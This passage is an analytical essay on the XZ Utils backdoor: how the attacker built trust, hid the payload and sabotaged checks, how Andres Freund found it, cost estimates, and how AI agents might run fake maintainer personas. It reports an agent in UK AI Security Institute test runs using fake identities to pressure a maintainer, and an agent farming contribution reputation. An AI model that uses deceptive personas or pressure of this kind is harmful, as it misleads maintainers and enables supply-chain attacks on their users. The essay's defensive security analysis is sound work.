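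None of this hid the library itself, which anyone could examine on the disk of an affected machine. Using the backdoor could also leave traces. The Akamai Security Intelligence Group (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, observed that the attacker's commands would run directly under sshd, whereas a normal login first starts a command shell for the user. A company that monitors which programs start other programs might notice the difference.

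### The supporting moves

Hans Jansen's June 2023 patches introduced ifunc, which let the payload start running early. The patches also had a legitimate purpose, a small gain in speed. Przymus and Durieux note that writing them took specific expertise. Collin has since removed ifunc from the project.

Ifunc was the feature that Tan had OSS-Fuzz disable that July. The stated reason was that it was incompatible with a tool for detecting memory errors, and Lins and colleagues accept that there were compatibility problems. They explain that the request was approved quickly because OSS-Fuzz had automatically marked it as ready to merge. OSS-Fuzz does this for changes from a project's listed contacts who have a history of contributions there, and Tan was by then one of them.

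The exclusion probably did less to help the backdoor avoid detection than Lins and colleagues suggest. The payload entered the library only when a Debian or RPM package was built from Tan's tarball, so a test build from the repository would not have contained it. The exclusion would have been more useful for hiding ordinary faults in the ifunc code, which might have led Collin to drop the feature before the attacker could use it.

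Tan also used a stray full stop to sabotage xz's support for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up rights it doesn't need. This limits the damage an attacker can do after taking control of the program. The xz command uses Landlock where it is available. The build process checks for it by compiling a tiny test program, and if that fails, it assumes that the system has no Landlock. Tan put the full stop in the test program, so it failed to compile on every system. On 30 March, a mailing-list member called sjw (2024) passed on the discovery, crediting people who had commented on GitHub, and Collin repaired the check the same day.

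The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the change to 28 February and places it in the configuration script. But the repository record that Velvindron (2024) posted to the list gives 26 February, and both it and Collin's notes place the dot in the files for CMake, an alternative build system. That location makes the dot's purpose harder to explain, because the backdoor depended on the configuration script, so packages that contained it would not have gone through the CMake check. Landlock also restricts the xz command, while the attack on sshd used liblzma. Cox thinks Tan was preparing something else. A typing error is also possible, but Collin calls the change sabotage, and an accident seems less likely because Tan had just planted a backdoor.

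Finally, the attacker needed distributions to adopt the new version. On 27 February, three days after the release, Tan began emailing Richard W.M. Jones about an update for Fedora 40, as Jones privately confirmed to Cox. Debian adopted version 5.6.1 on 27 March, two days after Jansen requested it. On 28 March, Tan filed a request for Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 from Debian. Freund alerted Debian to the backdoor the same day.

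The lobbying was probably meant to save time. Debian's unstable edition had carried 5.6.0 for about a month before Jansen asked for anything, and other distributions would have picked up a new version eventually. However, distributions stop accepting new versions some time before a stable release, and a package that misses the cutoff may have to wait for the next one. That delay would have mattered if Tan had timed the attack to that spring's releases. Packagers had reason to take a request from Tan seriously because maintainers routinely tell them about new versions.

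### What needed trust and what needed skill

Valsorda summed up the danger as "malicious, competent, authorized upstream in a widely used library". Tan gained the authority separately from the competence, by working on the project under one name for more than two years. Attackers could also gain authority by bribing an existing maintainer, which Lins and colleagues warn may become cheaper than creating a false one.

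Correcting documentation would not have taught the attacker how to hide a key in machine instructions. The long wait gave the attacker time to write and adapt the payload, but someone in the operation had to know how the Linux loader and OpenSSH work internally, or be able to learn. Without a maintainer's role, that person could have written the same payload but would have had no tarball to put it in. A patient maintainer with modest skills could still have published a malicious tarball, but it would probably have contained a cruder backdoor that other people could find and use.

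The table applies this distinction to each component. "In practice" means that an outsider could have proposed the change but would have needed Collin to accept it.

| Component | Maintainer rights? | High technical skill? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ifunc patches | No | Yes | An account without special rights sent them, and they required specific expertise |
| Exclusion of ifunc from OSS-Fuzz | Yes | No | The request passed easily because Tan was a listed project contact |
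| Payload and its hook in sshd | No | Yes | The author had to understand the loader and OpenSSH in detail |
| Single-key access and hidden logs | No | Yes | These were part of the payload and used advanced concealment |
| Placing the test files in the repository | In practice | No | Tan could add unreadable files without another person's approval |
| Altered build script in the tarball | Yes | Yes | Only a person who published releases could include it, and it had to change the build without breaking it |
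| Sabotaged Landlock check | In practice | No | It took one stray character |
| Lobbying of Fedora and Ubuntu | Helpful | No | Packagers expect to hear from a project's maintainer |
| Lobbying of Debian | No | No | Accounts with no visible history made the requests |

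## How the backdoor was found, and how time worked against the attacker

In late March 2024, Andres Freund was checking whether a colleague's change made PostgreSQL, the database he works on, one or two per cent slower. Differences that small are hard to measure if anything else is using the processor, so he looked for background activity on his Debian test machine. He saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time on routine failed login attempts from the internet, which sshd should have rejected almost at once.

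Freund, posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, a comment thread on the news site LWN, explained that he hadn't noticed anything while logging in, contrary to the popular story that his own slow login made him suspicious.

### From a busy processor to the release tarball

Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows which code is using the processor, and it pointed to liblzma. This made no sense, because a failed login gives sshd nothing to compress. It also reminded him of an odd warning from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors in running programs. The warning had appeared in his automated PostgreSQL tests about a month earlier, after some package updates. He had been about to travel and had not pursued it further. He told Oxide and Friends (2024), a technology podcast, that he had almost forgotten the episode, but his saved command history showed what he had examined at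 the time.

Freund then measured the delay. His published report says a login with a nonexistent username failed after 0.299 seconds with a clean library and after 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. Almost all of the extra half-second was computation, and it came before sshd began its own work. The payload searched for functions by name, and the attacker had disguised the names so heavily that every comparison was slow. Freund thinks he would probably have missed the backdoor if the attacker had disguised less or had postponed most of the searches until after start-up.

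The attacker's precautions still slowed Freund down. The debugger repeatedly failed to show where he was in the code, so he turned to a processor feature that records the exact path a program takes. When he compiled XZ Utils himself, he happened to use the archive that GitHub generates from the repository, and the problem disappeared. This made him suspect Debian. He found the malicious lines in Debian's copy of the source and had begun writing a report for Debian alone when he saw that the same lines were in the upstream tarballs. The lines referred to test files that one of the project's maintainers had added to the public repository.

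Someone who finds a security flaw normally tells the project's security contact first, but for XZ Utils that was Jia Tan. Freund feared that warning Tan would prompt him to break into every vulnerable machine while there was still time. On 28 March, Freund wrote privately to Debian and to a mailing list for distributions' security teams. He published his warning the next morning, only a few days after he became sure something was wrong.

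Some people thought even this short period of secrecy was too long, because an attacker might already be using the backdoor. Freund had wanted to give distributions time to prepare a replacement. Nobody yet knew that the backdoor required a particular private key, so he worried that other criminals would work out how to use it as soon as they read about it.

### Faults that other people reported to Tan

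Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024, and Gentoo users began seeing crashes the same day. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes the crashes to an ordinary bug in the ifunc code, because sshd on Gentoo did not load liblzma. Tan committed what seem to be honest fixes on 5 March.

The Valgrind errors were more dangerous because they came from the payload. They began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Freund believes the payload relied on certain data being at a fixed position in memory, and that the position was different in programs compiled with frame pointers, markers that help a profiler work out which function called which. Freund used frame pointers for his performance work. Fedora had recently made them its default for unrelated reasons, so the attacker's code failed there.

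Richard W.M. Jones wrote on the Fedora mailing list that Tan had been "very insistent" in emails that Fedora should update. Jones and his colleagues built 5.6.0 for Fedora 40 and 41. They then received reports of a Valgrind failure, which Jones also saw in his own projects, and notified Tan. They were right to report a fault in someone else's library, but this meant Fedora's testers were helping the attacker debug the backdoor.

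On 8 March, Tan committed a supposed fix that misled people about the cause. The real fix came a day later, in the replacement test files of version 5.6.1, only five days after the fault began appearing in Red Hat's distributions.

Distributions still had to adopt the repaired version, 5.6.1. Debian kept 5.6.0 until 27 March, and Freund examined that version. He isn't sure he would have found the backdoor if Debian had updated sooner. The accounts that lobbied Debian for the update didn't begin until sixteen days after the release.

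### The libsystemd change

On 29 February, a developer with the GitHub name teknoraver proposed that libsystemd load its compression libraries only when needed, to shrink the system image that Linux uses while starting up. The start-up signal from sshd needed no compression, so with this change, sshd would no longer load liblzma. The systemd developers merged the change on 5 March.

It would probably have stopped this version of the attack. A post on the Fedora mailing list said it would have, and Russ Cox thinks so too. Lennart Poettering, a systemd developer, objected that libselinux, a library for a Linux access-control system, also loads liblzma and could bring it into sshd. Solar Designer, a security specialist, found that libselinux did not load liblzma on the few systems he checked, but accepted that it might elsewhere. One such route would have loaded liblzma too late for the existing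 payload, though the attacker could have written a different payload.

Several people have suggested that the change hurried the attacker. Cox's timeline credits the idea to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who was speculating. Solar Designer wrote that "maybe" the change had prompted the attackers to act more quickly, and Freund told *Oxide and Friends* that he thought they had rushed the release because of it.

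The dates support this theory only modestly. Version 5.6.0 came out five days before teknoraver's proposal, so the attacker could have rushed that release only in response to earlier discussion. Cox found two mentions of the plan in late January, but Tan's preparatory changes to the test files also date from January. Freund also took the test files as a sign of haste because they appeared unused, but the project's tests did use them. Version 5.6.1 came out four days after the merge, which fits the theory better, but the Valgrind errors were already reason enough to release it quickly.

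The slow name search might also suggest haste. Freund offered another explanation, that less experienced people on the attacker's team had overused techniques more skilled colleagues had built for them. Nobody outside the operation can tell which explanation is right.

The libsystemd change was also a less immediate threat to the attack than its merge date suggests. A systemd developer, writing as bluca (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, explained that the change was in the development branch and would reach users with the next release. A distribution that combined the older libsystemd with the new XZ Utils would have stayed vulnerable until someone updated one of them. This gave the attacker a strong reason to get into that spring's distribution releases, whether or not anyone had rushed the code.

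### Why waiting was risky

The change to libsystemd shows a weakness in any plan that takes years, whatever the attacker knew about it. The attack needed distributions to keep patching sshd, systemd to keep loading liblzma, and Collin to keep ifunc. These people didn't know that an attacker was relying on their decisions, and any of them could have ruined the plan while tidying up their software. An attacker who must first spend two years earning trust needs the weakness to still be there at the end, and the chance that someone will remove it grows each month, whereas someone whose attack already works has to worry about such changes for only a few weeks.

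How much a change hurt the attacker depended on when it came. If systemd had stopped loading liblzma in the summer of 2023, the attacker would have lost the route into sshd but not Tan's place in the project. There would have been no malicious release to find, and Tan could have kept merging patches while the attacker looked for another route. After 24 February, the malicious files were in public archives. Tan could replace them in a later version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, so the next five weeks were probably more dangerous for the attacker than the previous 28 months.

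### Which systems received the bad versions

The compromised releases mostly reached editions of Linux used for testing. Red Hat announced on 29 March that the releases had shipped in Fedora Rawhide, its continuously updated development edition, and in the Fedora 40 beta. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* also lists Kali Linux and the package managers Homebrew and pkgsrc, and Risky Biz News' *Supply chain attack in Linuxland* lists the router firmware OpenWRT.

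In another reply to Freund, Solar Designer confirmed that Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's main business product, was not affected. Bruce Momjian, a PostgreSQL developer, wrote in *Security lessons from liblzma* (2024), a thread on the pgsql-hackers mailing list, that the backdoor had not reached most stable systems, such as Debian and Ubuntu.

| System | Shipped a bad version? | Remarks |
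|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Yes | Debian began returning to the old code on 28 March |
| Debian stable | No | |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Yes | Both were pre-release editions |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | No | |
| Ubuntu stable releases | No | Tan requested 5.6.1 for Ubuntu on 28 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed | Yes | |
| Kali Linux | Yes | |
| Arch Linux | Yes | Its sshd did not load liblzma |
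| Homebrew, pkgsrc and OpenWRT | Yes | The hidden script was written to act only in Debian or RPM package builds |

Distributions could respond quickly because a safe older version already existed. Debian published the old code under the version number "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1" so update programs would treat it as newer than the compromised package. On 30 March it also stopped building packages to reinstall its build machines from the stable edition, presumably in case the malicious code had affected them. Arch switched to building XZ Utils from the Git repository.

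### Luck and openness

Freund has always said that luck played a large part. NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* quotes him saying that "we got unreasonably lucky here", and that people could not count on it happening again. In other PostgreSQL release cycles, he spent less time on performance and might not have looked at the processor. His test server had fairly slow cores and he had turned off their speed boost, so the delay was much longer than it would have been on his laptop. He had also disabled password logins; otherwise, he might have assumed that sshd was busy with legitimate cryptography.

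LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* accepts that luck was important but adds that "chance favors the prepared development community". Open-source developers can investigate strange behaviour because they have the source and the tools to do so. Freund, for example, could compare Debian's copy with the upstream repository, read the build script, and look up who had added the test files. If sshd had been a closed commercial product, he could have measured the same delay but would probably have had to ask the vendor to explain it.

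Bryan Cantrill, a host of *Oxide and Friends*, made a stronger claim for openness. He suggested that because anyone could read the repository, the attacker had to hide the backdoor so elaborately that the disguise slowed the machine down. Freund disagreed. The tricks in the build process did not affect sshd's speed, and he thought the attacker could have put the whole attack in the repository without anyone noticing. Freund is probably right, because the slow part was the disguised name search in the compiled payload, and an attacker would want to disguise a compiled payload in a closed product too.

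Openness sped up the investigation but didn't ensure that anyone would start one. The Valgrind errors had been visible to developers on several systems for weeks. Freund later reread his own first report and decided that it contained enough information to find the problem, had he followed it up. Docker's *OpenSSH and XZ/liblzma* questions the saying that all bugs are shallow "given enough eyeballs", because there may not be enough people looking at all the code that everyone uses. In this case, quite a few people saw a symptom, but only one of them investigated it.

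Freund doubts that the backdoor would have stayed hidden for years in the form he found. But if a later version had cut the delay to a few milliseconds, he thinks the most likely way to find it would have been to investigate an actual break-in, and the attacker could have kept break-ins rare.

### The copies left on Docker Hub

Some copies of the backdoor remained available after the clean-up. Docker images are software bundles used to start containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, and many developers build their own images on top of someone else's. *Persistent Risk* (August 2025), by the security company Binarly, reported that twelve Debian images containing the backdoor were still on Docker Hub, the main public collection. Those with dates in their names were from 11 March 2024.

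Binarly found more than 35 compromised images, including derived images that other people had built on the Debian ones. Four of the derived images carried the newest tag available, so someone who chose the latest version would still have got the backdoor. The true number may well be higher, because Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and Binarly searched only a list it had compiled by hand. It also looked only for images based on Debian and did not search for images built on the derived ones.

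On 6 August 2025, Haruyama asked Debian on Binarly's behalf to remove ten of the images (*Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*, 2025). Debian's cloud team answered that the request should go to the people who maintained them. Tianon Gravi, a Debian developer, eventually refused, arguing that the images offered very little opportunity for attack, were extremely old, and came from development editions that nobody should have used in production even when they were new (quoted in It's FOSS, *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*).

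That is a reasonable assessment of the original images. The holder of the private key could exploit one only with network access to a container running an SSH server, and Docker notes that few people run SSH servers in containers. The argument is weaker for the derived images, whose users may not know that they are running an old development version of Debian. Binarly agreed that people should use up-to-date images but still considered leaving the compromised ones public a significant risk.

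Docker Hub can remove images quickly when their publisher wants them gone. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Docker and Aqua Security removed compromised images of Trivy, a security scanner, less than four days after the first exposure. Running those images during that time could have exposed a user's passwords and keys, whereas the old Debian images give an attacker nothing until the holder of the private key connects to one.

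## What the operation cost, and what AI agents do to that cost

The operation's budget is not publicly known. In the comments under LWN's article on the backdoor, a reader called tzafrir guessed that it took one "star" programmer and a few colleagues who worked part-time for several years. This reader thought a medium-sized criminal company could do that and might hope to earn the money back. Another reader, khim, answered "Three years" to the question of what the operation had cost.

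khim meant calendar time, while tzafrir was counting effort, which has a price. Nobody outside the operation knows how many hours it took, so any estimate of its cost has to rest on stated assumptions.

### Hours and wages

Someone had to write Tan's patches, answer emails and prepare releases over the 121 weeks between the first patch and the first backdoored release. Writing the payload took much rarer skills, though the same person may have done both jobs.

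The weekly hours spent running the persona are hard to estimate. Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits from the project. If Tan wrote about half of them, ten hours a week comes to roughly 2.4 hours per commit, including emails and reviews. That is a lot for a documentation fix but reasonable for difficult code. The public record is also incomplete. Collin wrote in June 2022 that Tan had been "helping a lot off-list", and private help does not show up in the commits. A tenth, a quarter and a half of a 40-hour week seem like fair low, middle and high assumptions.

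Hans Jansen's patches, which prepared XZ Utils for the payload, entered the code on 22 June 2023, and Tan added the finished payload 35 weeks later. The middle assumption for the work of building the payload is one specialist working full-time for those 35 weeks. The low assumption is 12 weeks of one person's work, and the high one is three specialists for the whole period.

The wages are also assumptions, set at $60 an hour for the persona's work and $120 an hour for the specialist's, including the employer's overheads. Over a full year of 2,080 hours, that is about $125,000 and $250,000.

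| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a 40-hour week spent on the persona | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Persona hours over 121 weeks | 484 | 1,210 | 2,420 |
| Persona cost at $60 an hour | $29,040 | $72,600 | $145,200 |
| Specialist hours | 480 | 1,400 | 4,200 |
| Specialist cost at $120 an hour | $57,600 | $168,000 | $504,000 |
| Total | $86,640 | $240,600 | $649,200 |
| Persistence cost per month (persona cost over 28 months) | $1,037 | $2,593 | $5,186 |

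The high total is more than seven times the low one, and different wages would widen the range further. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a useful but unsigned compilation that needs checking, lists a 2014 agreement in which the Italian spyware company Hacking Team paid a Singapore security firm about $60,000 a year for consulting. If that fee paid for one person working full-time, the rate was about $29 an hour. If everyone were paid that rate, the middle case would cost about $75,000.

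This estimate leaves out some costs. The attacker may have run unsuccessful personas in other projects, and a year of each would have added about $31,000 at the middle rate. Somebody also had to choose the target, hide where the work came from and keep the persona consistent. Tan still made mistakes. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records one commit with only a username in place of a name, one under the fuller name "Jia Cheong Tan", and one with a different email address, which Cox thinks may have been because Tan forgot to use the fake one.

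In all three cases, the waiting costs less than the skill. In the middle case, the payload costs more than five times as much as keeping Tan active for an extra year. These comparisons assume that running the persona was part-time work. A full-time persona would have cost about $290,000 over the same period, more than the middle estimate for the payload. No public evidence suggests that Tan's contributions needed a full-time person, but a cautious employer might have paid for one anyway.

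### What it would have cost to buy a way in

An attacker unwilling to wait could have tried to buy an exploit (a working method of using an existing flaw) that ran commands through OpenSSH without a login. The best-documented price for something close to this comes from the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying newly discovered flaws. On 7 November 2018, it offered $200,000 for the first successful code-execution attack on OpenSSH running on Ubuntu Server 18.04, and the offer was open until February 2019 (Gorenc, 2018, *Updates and New Targets Available in the Targeted Incentive Program*).

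The prize was only an offer, and nobody had yet won one for any of the programme's earlier targets, which included popular web servers. Entries had to use previously unknown flaws and get past the target's built-in protections. The following May, Gorenc (2019), in *Updates and Enhancements to the Targeted Incentive Program*, reported researchers' complaints that the deadlines left too little time to build a working exploit, and dropped the deadlines. So building an exploit also takes calendar time, though a buyer doesn't have to wait while it is built.

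The Zero Day Initiative gives its winning flaws to the software's makers to fix. An attacker needs a seller who will keep the flaw secret, and so has to buy in a different market. In 2018, Zerodium, a broker that bought exploits for offensive use, advertised prices of $50,000 to $500,000 for remote code execution on Linux, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium offers up to $500,000 for Linux Zero-Day exploits*.

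*Confirmed Historical Prices* gives a more specific figure of $250,000 for OpenSSH, from Zerodium's January 2019 list. That figure is doubtful because the compilation also gives $250,000 for the Apache and Microsoft IIS web servers, a price Zerodium had just doubled to $500,000, according to a copy of the 2019 changes posted by the blogger Patrick Durusau. The compilation may have mixed old and new prices, but OpenSSH does not appear in the part of the list that would show whether its price is also out of date.

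The middle estimate of $240,600 is close to the $200,000 offer, but that is a coincidence of the assumptions, and either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that brokers have typically paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum, which would make a real purchase cheaper. It also cites research by Dellago and colleagues, who found that advertised maximums rose by about 44 per cent a year. At that rate, $200,000 in late 2018 would have become nearly $600,000 by the time Tan sent the first patch. But the largest increases were for phone exploits, and there is no good reason to assume that prices of exploits for server software rose as fast.

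Planting the backdoor and buying an exploit probably cost amounts of the same order of magnitude, so on these figures the attacker did not obviously save money by waiting. An exploit buyer needs the whole price at once and a broker willing to deal, whereas the persona in the middle case cost about $2,600 a month, and the attacker could have stopped paying at any time.

The two purchases also differ in what they deliver. An exploit works immediately against machines already running the flawed software, but it stops working wherever administrators install a fix. On 1 July 2024, three months after Freund's warning, OpenSSH listed a flaw that might let an attacker run code remotely on a long series of sshd versions. If anyone had privately bought an exploit for it, that exploit began to lose value that day.

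Buyers seem to price in this risk. *Confirmed Historical Prices* records that Hacking Team paid $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit in 2013, half at first and the rest in two monthly instalments. Such terms are probably meant to let the buyer stop paying if someone fixes the flaw. Exclusive access also costs more. In a 2024 forum listing, one seller asked about $30,000 for a shared copy of an exploit for a remote-access product and about $60,000 for the sole copy. These are only asking prices, and even a sole buyer cannot prevent another researcher from finding the same flaw. The XZ backdoor did not have that problem, because nobody without the private key could have used it.

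But a planted backdoor may never ship. The XZ Utils operation took more than two years of work and, as far as anyone knows, gave the attacker no access to any server. If only one such attempt in three succeeded, the middle estimate would rise to about $720,000 per success, well above the published OpenSSH price.

khim saw another disadvantage. A company that trades in exploits can sell the same one to several customers, but a reusable backdoor is only valuable while it stays secret, so its owner has to keep it in-house. khim concluded that a medium-sized criminal firm would never plan such an operation, even if it had the people to carry it out.

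The design of the XZ backdoor weakens this argument. Each of the attacker's messages worked on only one server, so the holder of the key could have sold individual break-ins without handing over the key. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists a contract under which i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose files leaked in 2024, received $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. Five contracts of that size would have covered the middle estimate. However, each sale would have increased the risk of exposure, and this reasoning shows only that a business could have paid for the operation, not that one did.

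### What waiting replaced

The attacker needed the project's trust to publish a malicious release of XZ Utils, and patience was one of several ways to get it. They could also have stolen Collin's password and signing key, or paid someone who already had the right to publish.

Stolen credentials give an attacker quick access that doesn't last. Collin would probably have noticed a release he hadn't made, and a thief could not have answered questions about it for long without Collin finding out. Tan could answer such questions openly, even when Red Hat's testers reported errors that came from the payload.

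In his first public warning, Freund wrote that the committer was either directly involved or had a badly compromised system. He thought a compromise less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on various lists. Those discussions, which had kept the backdoor going while it was secret, later made it hard to believe that Tan was a victim.

The attacker could have bribed a maintainer for the role, but that would have meant revealing what they wanted, and an honest maintainer could have refused and warned others. Even an insider who accepted would have remained a witness. *Confirmed Historical Prices*, citing the US Justice Department, describes a former general manager at a US defence contractor who sold eight stolen exploits to a Russian broker for $1.3 million, or about $162,000 each. A court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He sold finished exploits rather than a place in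 a software project, so the price is only a rough guide, but it suggests that disloyal insiders with valuable access are not cheap. Tan gave the attacker an insider who did not have to be persuaded to betray an employer.

A purchased exploit is a less direct comparison because its price includes the skill of whoever found the flaw, got past the protections and tested the result. The XZ attacker had to supply that skill. Schneier (2024), in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, called the backdoor "a masterful piece of work" and said it "isn't something a hacker just whips up".

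The attacker still needed that skill, but waiting can reduce the number of skilled people required. A team that must attack this month needs several specialists at once, but one person with a day job, working twelve hours a week, could have done the same 1,400 hours of work (the middle estimate) in a little over two years. That is about as long as Tan took to earn trust.

### Running a persona with AI agents

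Przymus and Durieux warned that increasing automation in software engineering might soon simplify "these complex and costly attacks". The obvious candidate for automation is the routine work that kept Tan visible, such as tests, documentation and small fixes.

*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) gives an idea of how little effort this work now takes. The maintainer of a group of modules on CPAN, the public archive of Perl software, describes 575 AI-assisted pull requests and 58 releases, which fixed security holes and memory leaks, among other things. The number of pull requests is more than half the number of commits that Przymus and Durieux collected for XZ Utils, and one pull request can contain several commits.

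In some ways, the comparison makes an attacker's work look easier than it would be. This maintainer had looked after the modules for years, so he knew what needed doing and could accept the results himself. He also says he reviewed every pull request and responded within days when changes broke something that had worked. AI did much of the writing, but he still had to spend time checking. A stranger who skipped the checking would soon become known for careless patches.

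Suppose an agent writes the persona's patches and messages, a human supervises it for one hour a week, and computing costs $100 a month. Over the same 28 months, supervision costs $7,260 and computing costs $2,800, so the persistence cost falls from about $2,600 a month to about $360. The whole operation still costs about $178,000, only a quarter less than the middle estimate, because the payload costs the same as before.

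The larger change is in how many personas one attacker can keep. In the middle case, running one persona by hand took ten hours a week. With AI agents, the same ten hours would be enough to supervise ten personas, which would cost about $100,600 over 28 months. The attacker could wait to pay for a payload until one persona had a useful position, much as Jansen's groundwork for the XZ payload came half a year after Tan gained commit access. One payload at the middle price would bring the total to about $268,600, or $28,000 more than the original operation. The attacker would then have ten attempts to find a maintainer who happened to need help, as Collin did.

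The ten attempts would not be independent, because agents built on the same model may write in similar ways and make similar mistakes, so the exposure of one could lead investigators to the others. Some projects that accept a new maintainer would also not be worth attacking. The calculation also depends on an hour a week being enough to maintain a false identity for years, which nobody has demonstrated.

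AI agents do much less to shorten the calendar time. An agent could show technical ability in an afternoon, but Collin was also looking for enough long-term interest, which people usually show by still being involved a year later. Submitting more patches in the first week would not be a substitute for that and might look odd.

At least one AI agent has already openly used its contribution record to recommend itself to a maintainer. In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket, received an email from an agent calling itself Kai Gritun. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent introduced itself as autonomous, claimed more than six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and asked to contribute to high-impact projects. Socket called such activity "reputation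 farming" and argued that agents able to submit huge numbers of pull requests could help set up supply chain attacks.

The case is weaker evidence of an attack than that phrase suggests. Tan's operator presented an invented person as real, whereas Kai Gritun told Lawson in the first lines of its email that it was an AI. An enthusiast who wanted to show off an agent or sell its services would have reason to send the same email. The case does support the claim about cost. Somebody set up an account that got contributions accepted and then used them as credentials to approach a stranger's project, and that person need not have written any of the code.

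An agent has also tried the kind of pressure that Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens put on Collin. In July 2026, during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, an agent used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept code. The maintainer refused. One refusal doesn't show how other maintainers would react, especially tired ones who want help. But even with people running them, the sock puppets were among the parts of the XZ operation that took the least effort, since the known complaints to Collin were a few short emails. Most of the effort went into Tan's useful work, which made the complaints seem reasonable.

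AI may also reduce the cost of the skilled work, which would matter more to the total. *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Pixee, reports that an AI system found a way to run code remotely on WordPress, a popular website program, for about $25 of computing. The $500,000 in the title may be too high, since *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists a 2019 offer of $100,000 from Zerodium for such an exploit. The $25 presumably leaves out people's time and unsuccessful searches. Even so, the gap is large enough that prices from 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to what an exploit costs now.

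If an attacker could find a flaw in sshd almost as easily, spending two years earning a maintainer's trust would make little sense. But OpenSSH is a harder target than most, and its developers can run the same searches. The more flaws they find and fix, the less time any exploit will remain useful. A backdoor might then become more attractive by comparison, because it is not an accidental flaw and only one key can open it, unless the same tools get good at detecting it. Easier exploits could therefore either replace patient attacks or encourage them, depending on whether attackers or maintainers put AI to use faster.

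### When patches stop being evidence of commitment

Before AI could write good patches, a maintainer who received one could infer that someone cared enough about the project to spend an evening on it, as well as that the code was useful. Tan's work was worth about $72,600 on the middle estimate, and few people would do that much work on a small compression library for bad reasons. Collin could reasonably treat it as a sign of commitment, and the attacker was able to mislead him by actually doing the work.

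An agent's patch may be as useful as a person's, but it is almost no evidence of commitment. If maintainers adjust to this, they will also place less trust in the low-effort persona described above, and agents will save attackers less work.

OpenClaw is one project under pressure to adjust. Greptile's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* describes a dramatic rise in pull requests, many of them AI-generated and of low quality, and a significant fall in the share merged. Kai Gritun's merged pull requests were in this same project. Maintainers would have rejected bad code from anyone, so the lower merge rate doesn't prove that they had become more suspicious of newcomers. But Tan needed a lot of Collin's attention, and a newcomer is likely to get less of a maintainer's attention when hundreds of other strangers are waiting.

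The cost of reviewing code has not fallen as much as the cost of writing it. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, reviews a pull request by starting eight agents with different jobs, running the complete software and uploading screenshots. The maintainers like the results, but the process is so expensive that they now use it for only some pull requests. Because contributors can create work for them at almost no cost, the maintainers have good reason to decide whose submissions to read before looking at the code.

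In its analysis, Greptile compares this to how email providers came to deal with spam. It expects open source to need something like their reputation systems, which judge a message partly by its sender, and mentions Vouch, a tool that lets projects manage whom they trust. Such a system would make it harder for an unknown agent to get its patches considered, even if they looked plausible.

A reputation system might not deter a patient attacker. It gives people a reason to build up a reputation, which is what Socket accused Kai Gritun's operator of doing, and an account that did honest work for two years would pass. Much depends on what the project checks. If it counts accepted patches, agents can supply them, and if it checks the account's age, an attacker with agents can keep ten accounts ageing for about $3,600 a month. A requirement that an existing member has met the newcomer or worked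 with them elsewhere would be much harder for an agent to meet, though many honest contributors would have trouble with it too.

Maintainers' rules have not clearly settled on any of these. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* describes a policy on a different concern, whether maintainers are honest about their own use of AI. It argues that AI is already part of open-source maintenance and that projects should say so and set limits. Its author asks people to trust the results because he reviewed each change and has been accountable for the modules for years. That is a good reason to trust him, but Tan could have said much the same about XZ Utils by the end of 2023.

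## When waiting pays an attacker who must earn trust

Maintainers make newcomers prove themselves because an online name is very easy to replace. Someone expelled from a project under one name can return the next day under another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects a community.

They retell a newspaper story about a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories. In a group for parents of premature babies, a girl kept up a similar deception for months. The resulting suspicion burdened honest people who had done nothing to cause it. The parents agreed to give a coordinator information to verify their identities, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

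### Why newcomers pay dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs each round. Each scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater scores 2 and the other loses 1. A fixed share of players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the moves made under each name, but a veteran who takes a new name looks like a newcomer.

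If names were permanent, players could keep each other honest by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous round. This threat doesn't work when players can change names at will, because the offender can return as someone else. The whole community could in theory deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

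A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues", which means that veterans cheat them some of the time and they cooperate anyway. A veteran who took a new name would be treated as a newcomer again, so veterans have a reason to keep their existing names in good standing. If players stay ten rounds on average and mistakes are very rare, then by the paper's formula veterans cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of rounds. A large community still gets about 95 per cent of the benefit of full cooperation.

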